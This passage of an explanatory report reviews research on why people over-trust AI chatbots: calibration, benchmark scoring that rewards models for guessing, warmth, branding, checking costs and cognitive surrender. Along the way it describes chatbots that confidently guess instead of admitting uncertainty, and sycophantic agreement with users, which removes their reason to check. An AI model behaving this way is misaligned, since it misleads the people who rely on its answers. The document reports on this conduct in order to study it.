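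Carry-over and slow learning together can keep someone relying on a system that is usually wrong. For example, two users, Ana and Ben, are about to use the assistant for grammar, where it is right 30% of the time. Ana has just finished the picture questions and estimates its accuracy on them at 85%. Ben has just finished a task where the assistant did badly, and estimates its accuracy on that task at 45%. With a carry-over of 3 points per 10, the 40-point gap between their estimates becomes a 12-point gap on grammar. If Ben starts the grammar task expecting 58% accuracy, Ana starts it expecting 70%.

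Let *n*₀ be 10 for both, so that Ana's initial belief of 70% counts as seven right answers and three wrong ones. If the assistant's first answer is wrong, Bayes' rule lowers her belief by 6.4 points, to 63.6%. After ten answers, three of them right, the combined count is ten right out of twenty, so her belief should be 50%. At half the Bayesian rate, her belief falls only 10 points, to 60%.

| | Ana | Ben |
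|---|---|---|
| Belief at the end of the previous task | 85% | 45% |
| Opening belief about grammar | 70% | 58% |
| After ten answers, by Bayes' rule | 50% | 44% |
| After ten answers, at half the rate | 60% | 51% |

If Ana and Ben each expect to get 55% right on their own and use the assistant whenever it seems better, Ben now works alone, while Ana still uses the assistant for grammar, even though it has just been wrong seven times out of ten. With full Bayesian learning, she would have stopped too. The half rate summarizes short runs and cannot hold indefinitely, because it would leave Ana's belief stuck near 50% however many errors she saw.

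In the experiment, participants' belief in the assistant best predicted whether they handed it a question. Each additional ten points of belief raised the odds by roughly 17% to 20%, while confidence in their own ability lowered them. Participants also saw the correct answer after every round, which chatbot users often don't. Someone who asks a chatbot about a medicine dose, for example, usually isn't told afterward whether the answer was right.

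### Whether errors on easy tasks cost extra trust

If people judge AI by human standards, a system that fails at easy tasks should lose more users than one that fails equally often at hard ones. *Effects of Generative AI Errors on User Reliance Across Task Difficulty* (Anthis, Cha and colleagues, 2026) tested this with 577 American adults and found no significant difference.

Participants watched an AI tool attempt ten diagrams, from simple chains of three boxes to larger ones with branches. Depending on the group, the tool failed on one, three or five of them, and the failures were on either the simplest diagrams or the most complex. Participants then bid for the chance to use the tool on new diagrams, earning $0.50 for each one on which the tool succeeded.

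More errors led to lower bids, which averaged $0.27 after one error, $0.24 after three and $0.21 after five. Bids differed little between people who had seen failures on easy diagrams ($0.23) and those who had seen failures on hard ones ($0.25, p = 0.161).

This result is weaker evidence against projection than it may seem. Anthis and colleagues designed the study to detect differences of about five cents. The margin of error allows for a penalty of two or three cents, which is as much as participants deducted for two additional errors. The average bid also cannot show whether people learned where the tool was weak. The new diagrams ranged from easy to hard, so someone who had noticed that the tool failed on easy diagrams could bid less for those and more for hard ones, and the average would barely change.

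Two other results suggest projection. Errors on easy diagrams lowered participants' ratings of how useful AI would be to them, but the effect was only just significant in a one-sided test (p = 0.036). A two-sided test would have given a p-value of about 0.07. Among people who rarely read or watch anything about AI, those who saw five errors on easy diagrams bid significantly less than those who saw five on hard ones. The researchers had not predicted this difference and found it in an exploratory analysis.

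Anthis and colleagues suggest that it matters whether a system's pattern of errors matches what people expect, which they call *alignment*, and whether people can see the pattern clearly, which they call *clarity*. People aren't confused by a calculator, even though it is superhuman at arithmetic and useless at conversation. In the diagram study, the errors were all at one end of the difficulty scale and participants saw a summary of them, so even an unexpected pattern was easy to grasp. Dreyfuss and Raux's participants saw only one answer before revising their predictions, and had to rely mostly on their own sense of difficulty.

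This could reconcile the two studies, but nobody has yet tested it by varying clarity and difficulty in the same experiment. The studies also differ in the task, the AI and whether people stated a probability or risked money. It is therefore unclear whether projection fades once people have seen enough of a system, or continues to shape their beliefs without much effect on their bids. The parenting experiment shows that projection can affect choices in at least one setting, where people had no clear pattern to learn.

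### Expecting an AI to choose as people do

Some tasks have no single correct answer because the best choice depends on the person. *Human Misperception of Generative-AI Alignment* (He, Shorrer and Xia, 2026) reports a January 2025 experiment in which 300 people made economic decisions, such as how much of a sum to gamble or give away, and then predicted what the AI chatbot GPT-4o would choose on a user's behalf.

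In every problem, participants' average prediction of GPT-4o's choice was much closer to their own average choice than to what GPT-4o chose. Individuals also tended to expect the chatbot to share their preferences, so those who gave more away expected it to be more generous. A later experiment with 300 new participants found that people projected their preferences onto other humans about as strongly but predicted other humans' choices far more accurately.

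He and colleagues use a mathematical model to show how this belief could make a better AI harmful. In the model, the loss from a choice is the square of its distance from the ideal one. A user who sticks to a safe default loses 1 on average, and she would lose more than that in effort by finding the ideal choice herself. An AI that misses the ideal by 2.1 would give her a loss of 4.41. She notices only half of its bias, so she expects a loss of 1.05², or 1.10, and keeps to the default. Developers then improve the AI so that it misses by 1.9. She now expects a loss of 0.95², or 0.90, so she lets the AI decide, and her actual loss rises from 1 to 3.61.

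*The Scaling Paradox in Human–AI Collaboration* (Qi and Wang, 2026) reaches a similar conclusion about work. In its model, employees divide limited effort among projects and put less into each as they come to believe the AI is more capable. If they overestimate it, then over some range of sizes a larger system can reduce what they and the AI achieve together, because the lost effort outweighs the technical gain. If they underestimate it, larger systems still help, but more slowly. Neither model is evidence of how often such losses happen.

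### Why experience does not always correct the belief

In a study by He and colleagues, participants with more experience of generative AI predicted GPT-4o's choices no more accurately than those with less, and projected their own preferences onto it about as much. Frequent users may never have seen a chatbot decide how much of their money to gamble, so this result does not rule out that they learn to judge AI better on tasks they do every day. In Biswas and colleagues' experiment, participants who rated their AI literacy more highly gave higher estimates of the assistant's accuracy before they had seen it answer anything.

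People's experience of a system also depends on which tasks they choose to give it. Someone who abandons a chatbot after one absurd answer will not see the good answers that might have changed her mind. Qi and Wang describe a related model by De Véricourt and Gurkan, published in 2026. In that model, people who supervise a machine may never learn whether it is better than they are, partly because they try it in too few situations and partly because of how they choose which of its decisions to verify.

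Even plentiful feedback may be about the wrong tasks. The woman who checked the chatbot's grammar would have to compare some of its answers about medicines with a reliable source to learn how good they are. She has little reason to do so if the grammar has already convinced her that the chatbot is competent.

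## How confident answers and product claims raise trust

A parent who asks a chatbot for a child's medicine dose may be unable to tell whether the answer is right, and may judge it instead by how fluent, detailed and confident it sounds. In a person's answer, these qualities are some evidence of knowledge, since a student who is bluffing often becomes vague when asked for specifics. A language model can write just as fluently about a drug it has little data on, so fluency is much weaker evidence that its answer is right.

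People still treat a plausible-sounding answer as a sign of reliability. *The Decision to Verify* (Yazan, Situmeang and Verberne, 2026) cites a study in which several participants thought a chatbot more reliable than web search because its answers "sounded reasonable" or "made sense". Participants who mainly used the chatbot were more confident even when their accuracy was low.

Almost all of these users must know that chatbots make mistakes. In *What People See (and Miss) About Generative AI Risks*, Li, Bickersteth and colleagues (2026) surveyed 960 Americans and found widespread awareness of *hallucinations*, the plausible falsehoods that language models sometimes produce. But knowing that some answers are false does not help users identify which ones.

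### Model confidence and reader confidence

A language model assigns probabilities to possible continuations of a text. When it answers a multiple-choice question, the probability it gives to the chosen letter can serve as a measure of its internal confidence. Chatbots do not normally display this number, so readers have to judge the model's confidence from its wording.

Confidence is well calibrated if answers given with 80% confidence are right 80% of the time. To measure how far a system falls short, researchers sort its *N* answers into groups of similar confidence, compare each group's average confidence with its accuracy, and weight the differences by the number of answers *n* in each group:

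$$\text{calibration error} = \sum_{m} \frac{n_m}{N} \times \left|\text{confidence}_m - \text{accuracy}_m\right|$$

Suppose a system gives 100 answers. It assigns 90% confidence to 60 of them and gets 45 (75%) right. It assigns 60% confidence to the other 40 and gets 24 (60%) right. The calibration error is 0.6 × 0.15 + 0.4 × 0 = 0.09, or 9 percentage points.

A low calibration error is not enough to make confidence useful. This system is right 69 times out of 100. If it gave every answer a confidence of 69%, its calibration error would be zero, but nobody could use that number to find the 31 wrong answers. A second measure, discrimination, is how often a randomly chosen right answer has higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one. Guessing scores 0.5 and perfect discrimination scores 1.

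In *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know*, Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2024) applied both measures to models and to people who read the models' answers. GPT-3.5 and PaLM2 answered multiple-choice questions from an academic benchmark, and a version of GPT-4o answered trivia questions. Participants read each answer with the model's explanation and estimated the chance that the answer was right.

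| Discrimination between right and wrong answers | GPT-3.5 | PaLM2 | GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model's internal confidence | 0.75 | 0.75 | 0.78 |
| Readers' confidence | 0.59 | 0.60 | 0.59 |

The models' internal probabilities contained a good deal of information about which answers were wrong, but very little of it reached the readers. Readers' calibration error was also much larger than the models'. On the multiple-choice questions, this was mostly because readers overestimated the models' accuracy.

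Part of that overestimate may come from the choice of questions. Steyvers and colleagues deliberately included many on which the models had low confidence, so GPT-3.5 was right on only 55% and PaLM2 on 50%. Someone expecting an ordinary mix of questions would have guessed too high. Participants' poor ability to tell right answers from wrong ones is harder to dismiss, although most lacked the expertise to judge the content. On the multiple-choice questions, they gave the model's answer 82% of the time. When they overruled it, they were right in 33% of cases, while the model's answer was right in 39%.

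In a second experiment, the explanations were long (a median of 115 words for GPT-3.5), short (34 words), or just a bare statement such as "I am not sure that the answer is [A]". Readers trusted an answer less when the text expressed doubt and more when the explanation was longer. But they were no better at telling correct answers from incorrect ones with long explanations (a discrimination score of 0.54) than with bare statements (0.57).

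This may be because the researchers recorded the model's multiple-choice answer before prompting it to explain that answer, so wrong answers came with a justification too. Longer explanations gave readers more reasons to believe an answer but no better way to test it. The models date from 2022 to 2024, and newer ones may explain their answers differently, but readers face the same problem whenever a system justifies an answer it has already chosen.

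### Why language models guess

It would help if models said "I don't know" more often. In *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025), Kalai, Nachum and colleagues argue that training makes some false answers likely and that the way models are scored then discourages developers from removing them. Most of the researchers worked at OpenAI.

The first half of the argument concerns *pretraining*, in which a model learns to predict text from a huge collection of documents. A model can learn spelling because it follows patterns, but birthdays follow none. If a person's birthday is missing from the training data, nothing distinguishes the true date from the other 364.

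Kalai and colleagues make this precise by turning writing into a yes-or-no problem. Mix valid statements and random errors in equal numbers, and use the model's own probabilities to sort them. For a model whose probabilities are well calibrated, and where wrong answers far outnumber right ones, the following holds approximately:

$$\text{rate of false statements} \geq 2 \times \text{rate of sorting mistakes}$$

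When there is no pattern to learn, a model can only guess whether a statement is true, and it is wrong half the time. The statements it produces on that subject will then be nearly all false.

The number of facts that appear only once in the training data gives a rough estimate of how many are missing, just as a birdwatcher who has seen many species only once can expect that there are others she has not seen. If 20% of the birthdays in the data appear exactly once, a pretrained model should get at least about 20% of birthdays wrong, even if every document is accurate.

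A finished product could still avoid false answers by looking up a fixed list of facts and replying "I don't know" to everything else. Developers also train models further after pretraining, which reduces many errors but can worsen calibration. GPT-4's probabilities matched its accuracy closely before this training and less closely afterwards.

The second part of the argument is that the tests developers use to compare models reward guessing. Suppose a test gives one point for a right answer and nothing for a wrong answer or "I don't know". A model that guesses with a chance *p* of being right averages *p* points, and a model that abstains gets zero. On average, guessing therefore never scores lower than abstaining, and it scores higher whenever it has any chance of being right. Nine of the ten popular benchmarks that Kalai and colleagues examined were marked this way.

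A penalty changes the calculation. If a wrong answer costs *L* points, a guess is worth *p* − (1 − *p*) × *L*, which is positive only when:

$$p > \frac{L}{1+L}$$

If a wrong answer loses one point, a model should answer only when it is more than 50% likely to be right. If a wrong answer loses three points, the threshold rises to 75%.

OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate* (2025) gives results for two of the company's models on SimpleQA, a test of short factual questions. The older o4-mini answered 24% correctly and 75% wrongly, and declined 1%. The newer gpt-5-thinking-mini answered 22% correctly and 26% wrongly, and declined 52%. The scores per 100 questions under three marking schemes would be:

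| Penalty for a wrong answer | o4-mini | gpt-5-thinking-mini |
|---|---|---|
| None | 24 | 22 |
| 1 point | −51 | −4 |
| 3 points | −201 | −56 |

The usual scoring ranks the older model higher, although it gave nearly three times as many false answers. With either penalty, both models would have scored higher by declining every question. The newer model was still wrong in more than half of the answers it gave.

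A follow-up in *Nature* shows how scoring models on accuracy can discourage a simple way to reduce wrong answers. In *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2026) had Gemini 3 Pro, GPT-5, Grok 4 and Claude Opus 4.5 answer each SimpleQA question twice and abstain if the two answers conflicted. All four models gave fewer wrong answers, but also fewer right ones, because they sometimes withheld a correct answer when the two conflicted. A developer that adopted the method would therefore fall in any ranking based on accuracy.

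Kalai and colleagues propose stating the penalty for wrong answers in the question, so that a model can guess only when there is no penalty. They report that the cautious OpenAI model becomes more accurate than o4-mini when the instructions specify that only right answers count.

The mathematics shows that right-or-wrong marking rewards guessing, but not how much of the guessing in commercial chatbots comes from developers chasing scores. The rankings put pressure on companies but do not fully excuse them, because developers decide what to train for. OpenAI, for example, released a model that gave up two points of accuracy to avoid many false answers.

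### Whether newer models abstain more

The two OpenAI models differ greatly in how often they decline to answer, but that is one comparison on one test. *AA-Omniscience* (2025) introduced a broader benchmark that penalises wrong guesses. Its 6,000 questions cover six fields, including law and health. Artificial Analysis, a company that tests AI models, publishes an index that subtracts the percentage of wrong answers from the percentage of right ones, with refusals counting as zero.

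The top score on Artificial Analysis's index rose from 33 in the spring of 2026, when Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview was first, to 44 after the September releases, when GPT-6 Astra was first. A model can score higher by knowing more or by guessing less. Subtracting the index from the accuracy of the most accurate model in each list gives some idea of which explains the rise.

| Most accurate model | Right | Wrong | Declined or only partly right | Wrong, as a share of all questions not answered correctly |
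|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spring: GPT-5.5 | 57% | 37% | 6% | 86% |
| Autumn: Claude Fable 5.1 | 67% | 24% | 9% | 73% |

Wrong answers fell by 13 percentage points. Most of that improvement came from right answers, which rose by 10 points, while questions left unanswered or partly answered increased only slightly. The two models come from different companies, so the table cannot show a trend within either company's products. It does show that a leading model in late 2026 still gave a wrong answer to nearly three in four of the questions it failed to get right.

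MiniCPM5-1B, a very small model, had the lowest rate on that last measure in the autumn list, at 1%. OpenAI suggests that size may not help here because a model that has learned no Māori can decline a question in Māori, while one that has learned a little must determine whether it has learned enough to answer.

This kind of progress has a drawback for users. Someone who asks Claude Fable 5.1 the benchmark's questions will get fewer false answers than from GPT-5.5, and so will have fewer chances to learn to recognize them. But the model still refuses too rarely for its refusals to show where it is weak.

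### Warmth and agreement

Tone can raise trust without adding any information about the answer. Yazan and colleagues gave 199 people six difficult factual questions along with a chatbot's answers, half of which were wrong. One group saw the answers in a neutral tone, while the other saw the same answers with emojis, emotional language and the opening "Amazing question!". Participants could search the web or ask other chatbots, and a browser extension recorded which pages they visited.

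A warm tone roughly doubled the odds that a participant agreed with the chatbot's wrong answers (p = 0.030). The estimated effect for right answers was almost the same size and just missed significance (p = 0.057). The simplest reading is that a friendly tone makes people more likely to accept any answer, though Yazan and colleagues treat the result as an effect on over-reliance in particular. When the chatbot was wrong, the warm group did not give significantly fewer correct answers. Each question had four options, and some participants who rejected the chatbot's answer chose another wrong one.

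Warmth had no clear effect on whether people checked, although the estimate was too imprecise to rule out a sizeable one. Checking was mostly a matter of personal habit, with 82 participants consulting an ordinary website for every question and 63 for none. Participants who trusted chatbots more were less likely to look elsewhere, but they reported their trust only after the task, so their experience in the experiment may have shaped it. Checking did not detectably depend on whether the chatbot was right.

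Agreement with the user is a subtler cue than warmth. *Hallucinations in Organization-backed AI advisors* (Blanchard, Garvey and O'Laughlin, 2026) lists conflict with what a person already knows as one thing that can make them suspect an answer. A chatbot that agrees with the person's view removes that conflict. AI researchers call this tendency to agree *sycophancy*.

Suppose a mother chooses between two possible doses and is right 60% of the time, while an independent adviser is right 80% of the time. They agree in 56% of cases (0.6 × 0.8 + 0.4 × 0.2), and she is right in 86% of those (0.48 / 0.56). In the other 44%, their disagreement gives her a reason to check. A chatbot that endorses whichever dose she mentions first never gives her that reason. If she takes its agreement for an independent opinion, she will be 86% sure of a dose that is right only 60% of the time.

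This calculation describes an extreme case, and real chatbots do contradict people. Some evidence supports the part about people. Yazan and colleagues cite research in which people failed to check results that confirmed their beliefs. In their own experiment, participants who felt more familiar with a topic were more likely to accept the chatbot's wrong answer about it. This may be because the wrong answers were common misconceptions, which sounded right to people vaguely familiar with the subject.

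### Names on the tool and claims by its maker

An organisation's name gives people another reason to believe its chatbot, often a sensible one, because an airline ought to know its own fares. In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), a passenger had relied on the airline's website chatbot, which gave him wrong information about claiming a bereavement discount. The correct policy was elsewhere on the site. The airline argued that the chatbot was a separate entity, but a Canadian tribunal rejected this and held the company responsible.

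The case establishes who pays for such an error, but it is less clear how much the tool's branding contributes to the error. Blanchard and colleagues reviewed 18 studies of how people handle faulty AI output and found little direct research on advisers backed by an organisation, and little on the effect of branding. Most of the experiments used search tools, quizzes or simulated advice. Nearly all recorded whether people relied on the output, but few measured whether anyone had become suspicious or tried to check it. So even when a cue changed reliance, it is often unclear at which step it did so.

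Sellers also make claims about their products, and regulators have acted against some of those claims. In September 2024 the US Federal Trade Commission (FTC) announced a case against DoNotPay, which had advertised its subscription service as "the world's first robot lawyer". According to the FTC, the company had never tested whether the chatbot's work was as good as a human lawyer's. DoNotPay settled for $193,000 and agreed not to claim, without evidence, that its service could replace a professional.

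Product claims can make a tool that works on one task seem reliable on others. Workado sold a tool for detecting AI-written text and advertised it as 98% accurate. In a 2025 case, the FTC alleged that the underlying model was built to classify academic writing and was right only 53% of the time on general text. A customer who tried the tool on a few student essays might have believed the advertisement.

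Claims of general competence are hard to reconcile with how unevenly these systems perform. In the spring results from Artificial Analysis, the top models in the six fields came from three companies, so no single product was best in all six. Li and colleagues found that people who knew about hallucinations were often unaware of failures that stem from how companies design and release their systems, so buyers may not think to ask how a seller arrived at its claim.

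Exaggerated advertising probably causes some over-reliance, but the FTC's cases do not measure this effect. The agency has to show that a claim was likely to mislead reasonable customers about something that matters to their decisions. It does not have to show that anyone accepted a wrong answer because of the claim. A customer might subscribe to a "robot lawyer" because of the slogan and still read every document carefully.

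To measure how product claims affect trust, researchers could give two groups the same system with different descriptions and count how many wrong answers each group accepts. Dreyfuss and Raux came close to this design when they compared a named AI with a nameless black box, but they varied how human the system seemed, and neither group read a claim about how good it was. The same gap between a name and its measured effect exists for driver-assistance systems, whose names can suggest that the car drives itself.

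## Why people accept wrong answers without checking

People can usually check a chatbot's answer on an official website, in a book or by working it out themselves. They often don't, and sometimes they are right not to, because checking takes time and most answers may be correct.

### When a check is worth its cost

Suppose the woman who trusts her chatbot on grammar asks it for the deadline of a tax form. If she misses the deadline, she will pay a fine of $500. Looking up the date on the tax office's website would take time that she values at $10. A check is worthwhile when:

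$$\text{chance of error} \times \text{loss} \times \text{chance of catching the error} > \text{cost of checking}$$

The website would reveal any error, so the chance of catching one is 1, and the check is worth its cost if the chatbot is wrong more than 2% of the time (10/500). She believes it is wrong 1% of the time, perhaps because its good grammar leads her to trust it on taxes too. She therefore expects the check to save her $5 on average and cost $10, so she skips it. If the chatbot is actually wrong about deadlines 10% of the time, the check would have saved her $50 on average.

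| Expected cost of 100 such questions | Never checking | Always checking |
|---|---|---|
| True error rate of 1% | $500 | $1,000 |
| True error rate of 10% | $5,000 | $1,000 |

She weighed the costs correctly and left the chatbot's wrong answer unchecked only because she overestimated its competence. A long run of right answers can also lead her to skip the check, by lowering the error rate she expects. If the error rate had been 1%, as she believed, skipping the check would have been the better policy, even though one answer in a hundred would have cost her $500.

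Real checks are less certain, and someone who finds an error still has to put it right. Huang, Xiao and Vishnoi (2026), in *Delegation and Verification under AI*, include both complications in a model of a worker who hands a task to an AI system. The net value of checking is:

$$(1-p_a)\,\big[(b+\ell)\,p_w - C_w\big]\,\phi(s) - C_v(s)$$

Here *p*ₐ is the AI's chance of being right, and *b* + *ℓ* is how much better off the worker is if the task succeeds than if it fails. Checking with effort *s* costs *C*_v(*s*) and finds an error with probability *φ*(*s*). If the worker finds an error, he redoes the task at a cost of *C*_w and succeeds with probability *p*_w.

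People who are bad at spotting errors have less reason to look for them. Suppose a worker uses an AI that is wrong 10% of the time, $500 is at stake, and he could redo the task for $50 with an 80% chance of success. Each error he finds is worth $350 to him (0.8 × 500 − 50), so a check that catches every error is worth $35 on average. If the check costs $10, he should do it. But if he would notice only one error in five, the same check is worth $7, and he should skip it even if he knows exactly how unreliable the AI is.

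Huang and colleagues also show how an employer can end up with too little checking even when workers act rationally. If an AI is wrong 10% of the time, and each error costs the firm $500 but the employee only $50, a check that always catches errors is worth $50 to the firm and $5 to the employee. He won't check if it takes $10 worth of effort. In the model, small differences in workers' ability to spot errors can also determine whether they check at all, so supervision may collapse abruptly rather than decline gradually. This result is theoretical, and experiments would have to test whether real people weigh errors and effort this way.

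### Cognitive surrender

In their January preprint *Thinking—Fast, Slow, and Artificial*, Shaw and Nave (2026) use the term *cognitive surrender* for adopting an AI's answer with minimal scrutiny. They contrast it with *cognitive offloading*, in which people give part of a task to a tool but keep thinking about the problem, as when an accountant uses a calculator. Their data cover 1,372 people and 9,593 trials.

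Participants solved seven puzzles adapted from the Cognitive Reflection Test, in which the first answer that comes to mind is wrong. In the test's best-known puzzle, a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together, and the bat costs $1 more than the ball. The ball costs 5 cents, but many people say 10.

Most participants could consult a chatbot, GPT-4o, shown beside each puzzle, but they did not have to open it or follow its answers. Hidden instructions made it give the tempting wrong answer to some randomly chosen puzzles and the right answer to the others, always with a short justification.

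In the first experiment, with 359 people, those without a chatbot solved 45.8% of the puzzles. Those with one solved 71.0% when it was set to give right answers and 31.5% when it was set to give wrong ones, a gain of 25 percentage points and a loss of 14 (15 in the abstract). Those with a chatbot opened it on slightly more than half of the puzzles. When they did, they followed 92.7% of its right answers and 79.8% of its wrong ones, so they were poor at telling the two apart.

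The figure of 79.8% overstates the damage, because many people would have given the chatbot's wrong answer anyway. If the chatbot affected only the puzzles on which people opened it, a loss of 14 points across all puzzles means a loss of about 27 points on those puzzles. On this rough estimate, only a third of the wrong answers people followed replaced a right one.

Shaw and Nave also infer surrender from the outcome, counting a participant as surrendering whenever she follows a wrong answer and as offloading when she rejects it and solves the puzzle. By that count, people surrendered in 73% of the cases in which they consulted a wrong chatbot. But a participant who read the justification carefully and found it convincing would count as surrendering, just like one who copied the answer at a glance.

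Access to the chatbot raised average confidence from 65% to 77%. Accuracy rose much less, from 46% to about 51%, since the chatbot was wrong about half the time. People who happened to receive more wrong answers were not significantly less confident.

In the second experiment, with 485 people, some participants had only 30 seconds per puzzle. Without the chatbot, their accuracy was 33%, compared with 47% for people without a time limit. But they did not consult the chatbot more often (50% of puzzles against 54%) or follow its wrong answers more often (72% against 75%).

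The third experiment, with 450 people, tested a remedy. Half the participants earned $0.20 and a ticket in a $20 lottery for each correct answer, and learned after every puzzle whether they were right.

| | No pay or feedback | Pay and feedback |
|---|---|---|
| Right advice followed | 87.6% | 92.2% |
| Wrong advice followed | 80.0% | 57.7% |
| Solved without the chatbot | 42.4% | 64.2% |
| Solved when the chatbot was right | 68.5% | 81.0% |
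| Solved when the chatbot was wrong | 30.7% | 45.5% |

Pay and feedback made people more selective, not just more suspicious. The gap between how often they followed right and wrong advice grew from 8 points to 35. But wrong advice from the chatbot still left them 19 points below their unaided score, compared with 12 points in the other group. The drop was larger because motivated people solved more puzzles by themselves, so they had more right answers to lose. Both drops are approximate because the unaided scores come from a single puzzle per person. Everyone in the treated group received both pay and feedback, so the experiment can't show which of them helped.

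Participants who trusted AI more followed more of its wrong answers, and those who scored higher on a short intelligence test followed fewer.

### Giving up on "I don't know"

The puzzle experiments required an answer, but outside the laboratory people can often decline to give one. In *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"*, Marcoccia, Quattrociocchi and Capraro (2026) measured how often they do. In five experiments, 3,132 people were asked six questions about visual details in films, such as the colour of the team's uniform in *Bend It Like Beckham*. They could always leave a question blank or say that they didn't know.

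The researchers chose these questions because Step 3.5 Flash, the language model that supplied the advice, got them wrong almost every time. The results therefore don't show how often chatbots are wrong in ordinary use. Some leading models also failed the hardest question but often answered the others correctly.

In the first experiment, people without AI declined to answer 36% of the questions, while people who could ask the model declined 6%. In a replication that used stored wrong answers, the figures were 44% and 3%. In the third of the larger follow-up designs, the advice appeared automatically rather than on request, and the share of questions declined still fell from 35% to 1%.

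Another of the experiments involved 843 people. Some of them gained $0.10 for each right answer, lost $0.10 for each wrong one and received nothing for declining to answer. Every question came with a reminder of these rules.

| | Declined | Right | Wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| No AI, no money at stake | 32% | 28% | 40% |
| AI, no money at stake | 2% | 11% | 87% |
| No AI, money at stake | 41% | 27% | 32% |
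| AI, money at stake | 8% | 16% | 76% |

Without money at stake, access to AI advice raised the share of wrong answers by 47 percentage points. About 30 of those points came from questions people would otherwise have declined to answer, and 17 from questions they would have got right.

Only one experiment measured confidence. When no money was at stake, people's average confidence in their answers, on a scale from 0 to 100, was 30 without AI and 76 with it. When money was at stake, the averages were 38 and 74.

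Those ratings help explain why so few people declined. When a wrong answer costs as much as a right one earns, answering pays for anyone who is more than 50% sure, so people with an average confidence of 74 were acting sensibly on their beliefs when they answered. But they got only 17% of the questions right and declined 2%, which works out to an average loss of 38 cents over the six questions, compared with about 8 cents for people without AI.

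Capraro told IBM Think that participants seemed to be "outsourcing the judgment altogether". He contrasted this with earlier research in which people moved only part of the way towards a human adviser's opinion. The comparison is not quite fair, because someone who guesses 40 and hears 60 can settle on 50, but there is no halfway point between two kinds of vehicle in a film. A person with no idea of the answer also has no guess to average with the advice. The experiments had no group that received the same wrong answers from a human.

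### Whether people defer to AI or to any ready answer

Researchers can test whether AI has a special influence by showing everyone the same advice and varying only who supposedly gave it. Goulas, Megalokonomou and Sotirakopoulos (2026) did this with 1,339 schoolteachers in Greece in *Why do experts miss AI's errors?* Each teacher saw a pupil's work with a mark of 5 out of 10, attributed to either a colleague or an AI system, and then gave their own mark.

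The suggested mark of 5 was always wrong, and a checklist beside the work made this easy to see by labelling each of the pupil's five answers correct or incorrect. Some teachers saw work with four correct answers, which deserved 8, so the 5 was too harsh. The rest saw work with only one correct answer, which deserved 2, so the 5 was too lenient.

| Average distance from the fair mark | Colleague's mark | AI's mark |
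|---|---|---|
| Suggested mark too harsh | 1.38 | 1.58 |
| Suggested mark too lenient | 1.93 | 1.81 |

For harsh marks, Goulas and colleagues estimate that the AI label widened the distance by 0.30 points (22%) after adjusting for differences between the teachers. The unadjusted difference is 0.20 points (14%). For lenient marks, the label had no significant effect, but the estimate is too imprecise to rule out an effect of 0.30 points in either direction. A separate test found that the label's effect differed between harsh and lenient marks.

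A teacher who left the 5 unchanged would have been 3 points from the fair mark. Even when the harsh mark came from a colleague, teachers ended up 1.4 points away on average, nearly half of the original error. That gap is several times the additional effect of the AI label. No group marked the work without a suggestion, so some of the gap may reflect teachers' own views of what the work deserved.

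Megalokonomou told Monash Business School that people read strictness in an AI as competence. The teachers' ratings fit this explanation badly, since they rated the AI's ability below the colleague's even after a harsh mark. They also gave these ratings after choosing their own marks, so they may have been justifying a decision they had already made. Megalokonomou pointed out that teachers' distrust of AI did not make them more vigilant (interview in Dolan, 2026, *Teachers say they distrust AI but still accept its harsh grading mistakes*).

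A study led from Lancaster University, *Examining human reliance on artificial intelligence in decision making* (Pearson, Dror and colleagues, 2026), found no clear difference between AI and human advice. The 295 participants judged whether each of 80 faces was a photograph of a real person or computer-generated. Each face came with a prediction, attributed either to an algorithm or to 100 human experts, and half of the predictions were wrong.

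People who thought the predictions came from AI agreed with an average of 48.4 out of 80 and were 66% accurate. Those who thought they came from humans agreed with 46.9 and were 67% accurate. Neither difference was statistically significant, though a sample of this size could have missed a small effect.

Participants agreed with 76% of the right predictions and 43% of the wrong ones, which Pearson and colleagues interpret as strategic use of the guidance. But people who ignored the guidance would also have agreed with right predictions more often than with wrong ones, because they could judge many of the faces themselves. In earlier research, people without guidance were about 67% accurate on this kind of task. Someone that accurate would match 67% of the right predictions and 33% of the wrong ones without seeing them. The guidance therefore raised agreement by about 9 percentage points when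 it was right and 10 when it was wrong, which doesn't suggest that participants used it selectively.

Lancaster University's *Why relying on AI may lead to poor decision making* leads with another result and leaves out the similarity between the groups. Among people given AI guidance, those with more positive attitudes towards AI were worse at telling real faces from generated ones, but this pattern didn't appear among people given human guidance. This is weaker evidence than it sounds, because an effect can be significant in one group and not in another even if the groups hardly differ, and the published analysis doesn't report a direct test of the difference.

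Together, the two experiments suggest that people are swayed mostly by being given an answer, whoever supplies it. An AI label can modestly increase that influence, as it did for harsh marks, but no added effect appeared with the faces.

### Bias or sensible saving of effort

Some researchers think people accept wrong answers because of a bias that operates even when checking would be worthwhile. Others think accepting answers without checking is a sensible way to save effort, because AI is often right and time is limited. Both views predict that people will accept some wrong answers, so a high rate of acceptance doesn't show which view is right.

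Whether it is sensible to accept an answer depends on the evidence a person has beforehand. Marcoccia and colleagues argue that their results cannot reflect sensible delegation because the advice was usually wrong. This doesn't follow, because participants had no way of knowing that the researchers had picked questions the model would fail. Someone whose chatbot has been reliable on film trivia can reasonably expect it to be reliable again, so a participant can be wrong 87% of the time without having reasoned badly.

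Saving effort doesn't explain these results either. Leaving a question blank took the least effort, but people with access to AI requested advice on about five of the six questions, read it and typed an answer. Their high confidence suggests that they thought they were getting good answers, which in the checking model means they underestimated the chance of error.

The effects of money fit the effort-saving view better, because people who skip checks to save effort should take more care when mistakes cost more. When Marcoccia and colleagues put money at stake, requests for advice fell from 5.3 to 4.5 out of six in one experiment and from 5.4 to 4.9 in another. In Shaw and Nave's third experiment, people rejected wrong advice twice as often when they received pay and feedback. They still followed 58% of it, even though they had seen the chatbot make mistakes.

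That remainder could be bias, but it could also be a reasonable response to low pay. The chatbot was wrong about half the time, and motivated people solved 64% of the puzzles unaided. So working out a puzzle instead of accepting the chatbot's answer would have earned at most about 6 cents on average (0.5 × 0.64 × 20 cents), not counting the lottery. If each puzzle took a minute, that is less than $4 an hour. Experiments with such small rewards can show that people respond to incentives, but not that they would skip a check worth much more.

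Time pressure did not make people more willing to accept the chatbot's answers. This counts slightly against the view that they were weighing effort against benefit, since time pressure makes independent thought harder and so should have led them to accept more answers. But opening a chatbot and reading its reply also uses up part of the 30 seconds, so the pressure made both options harder.

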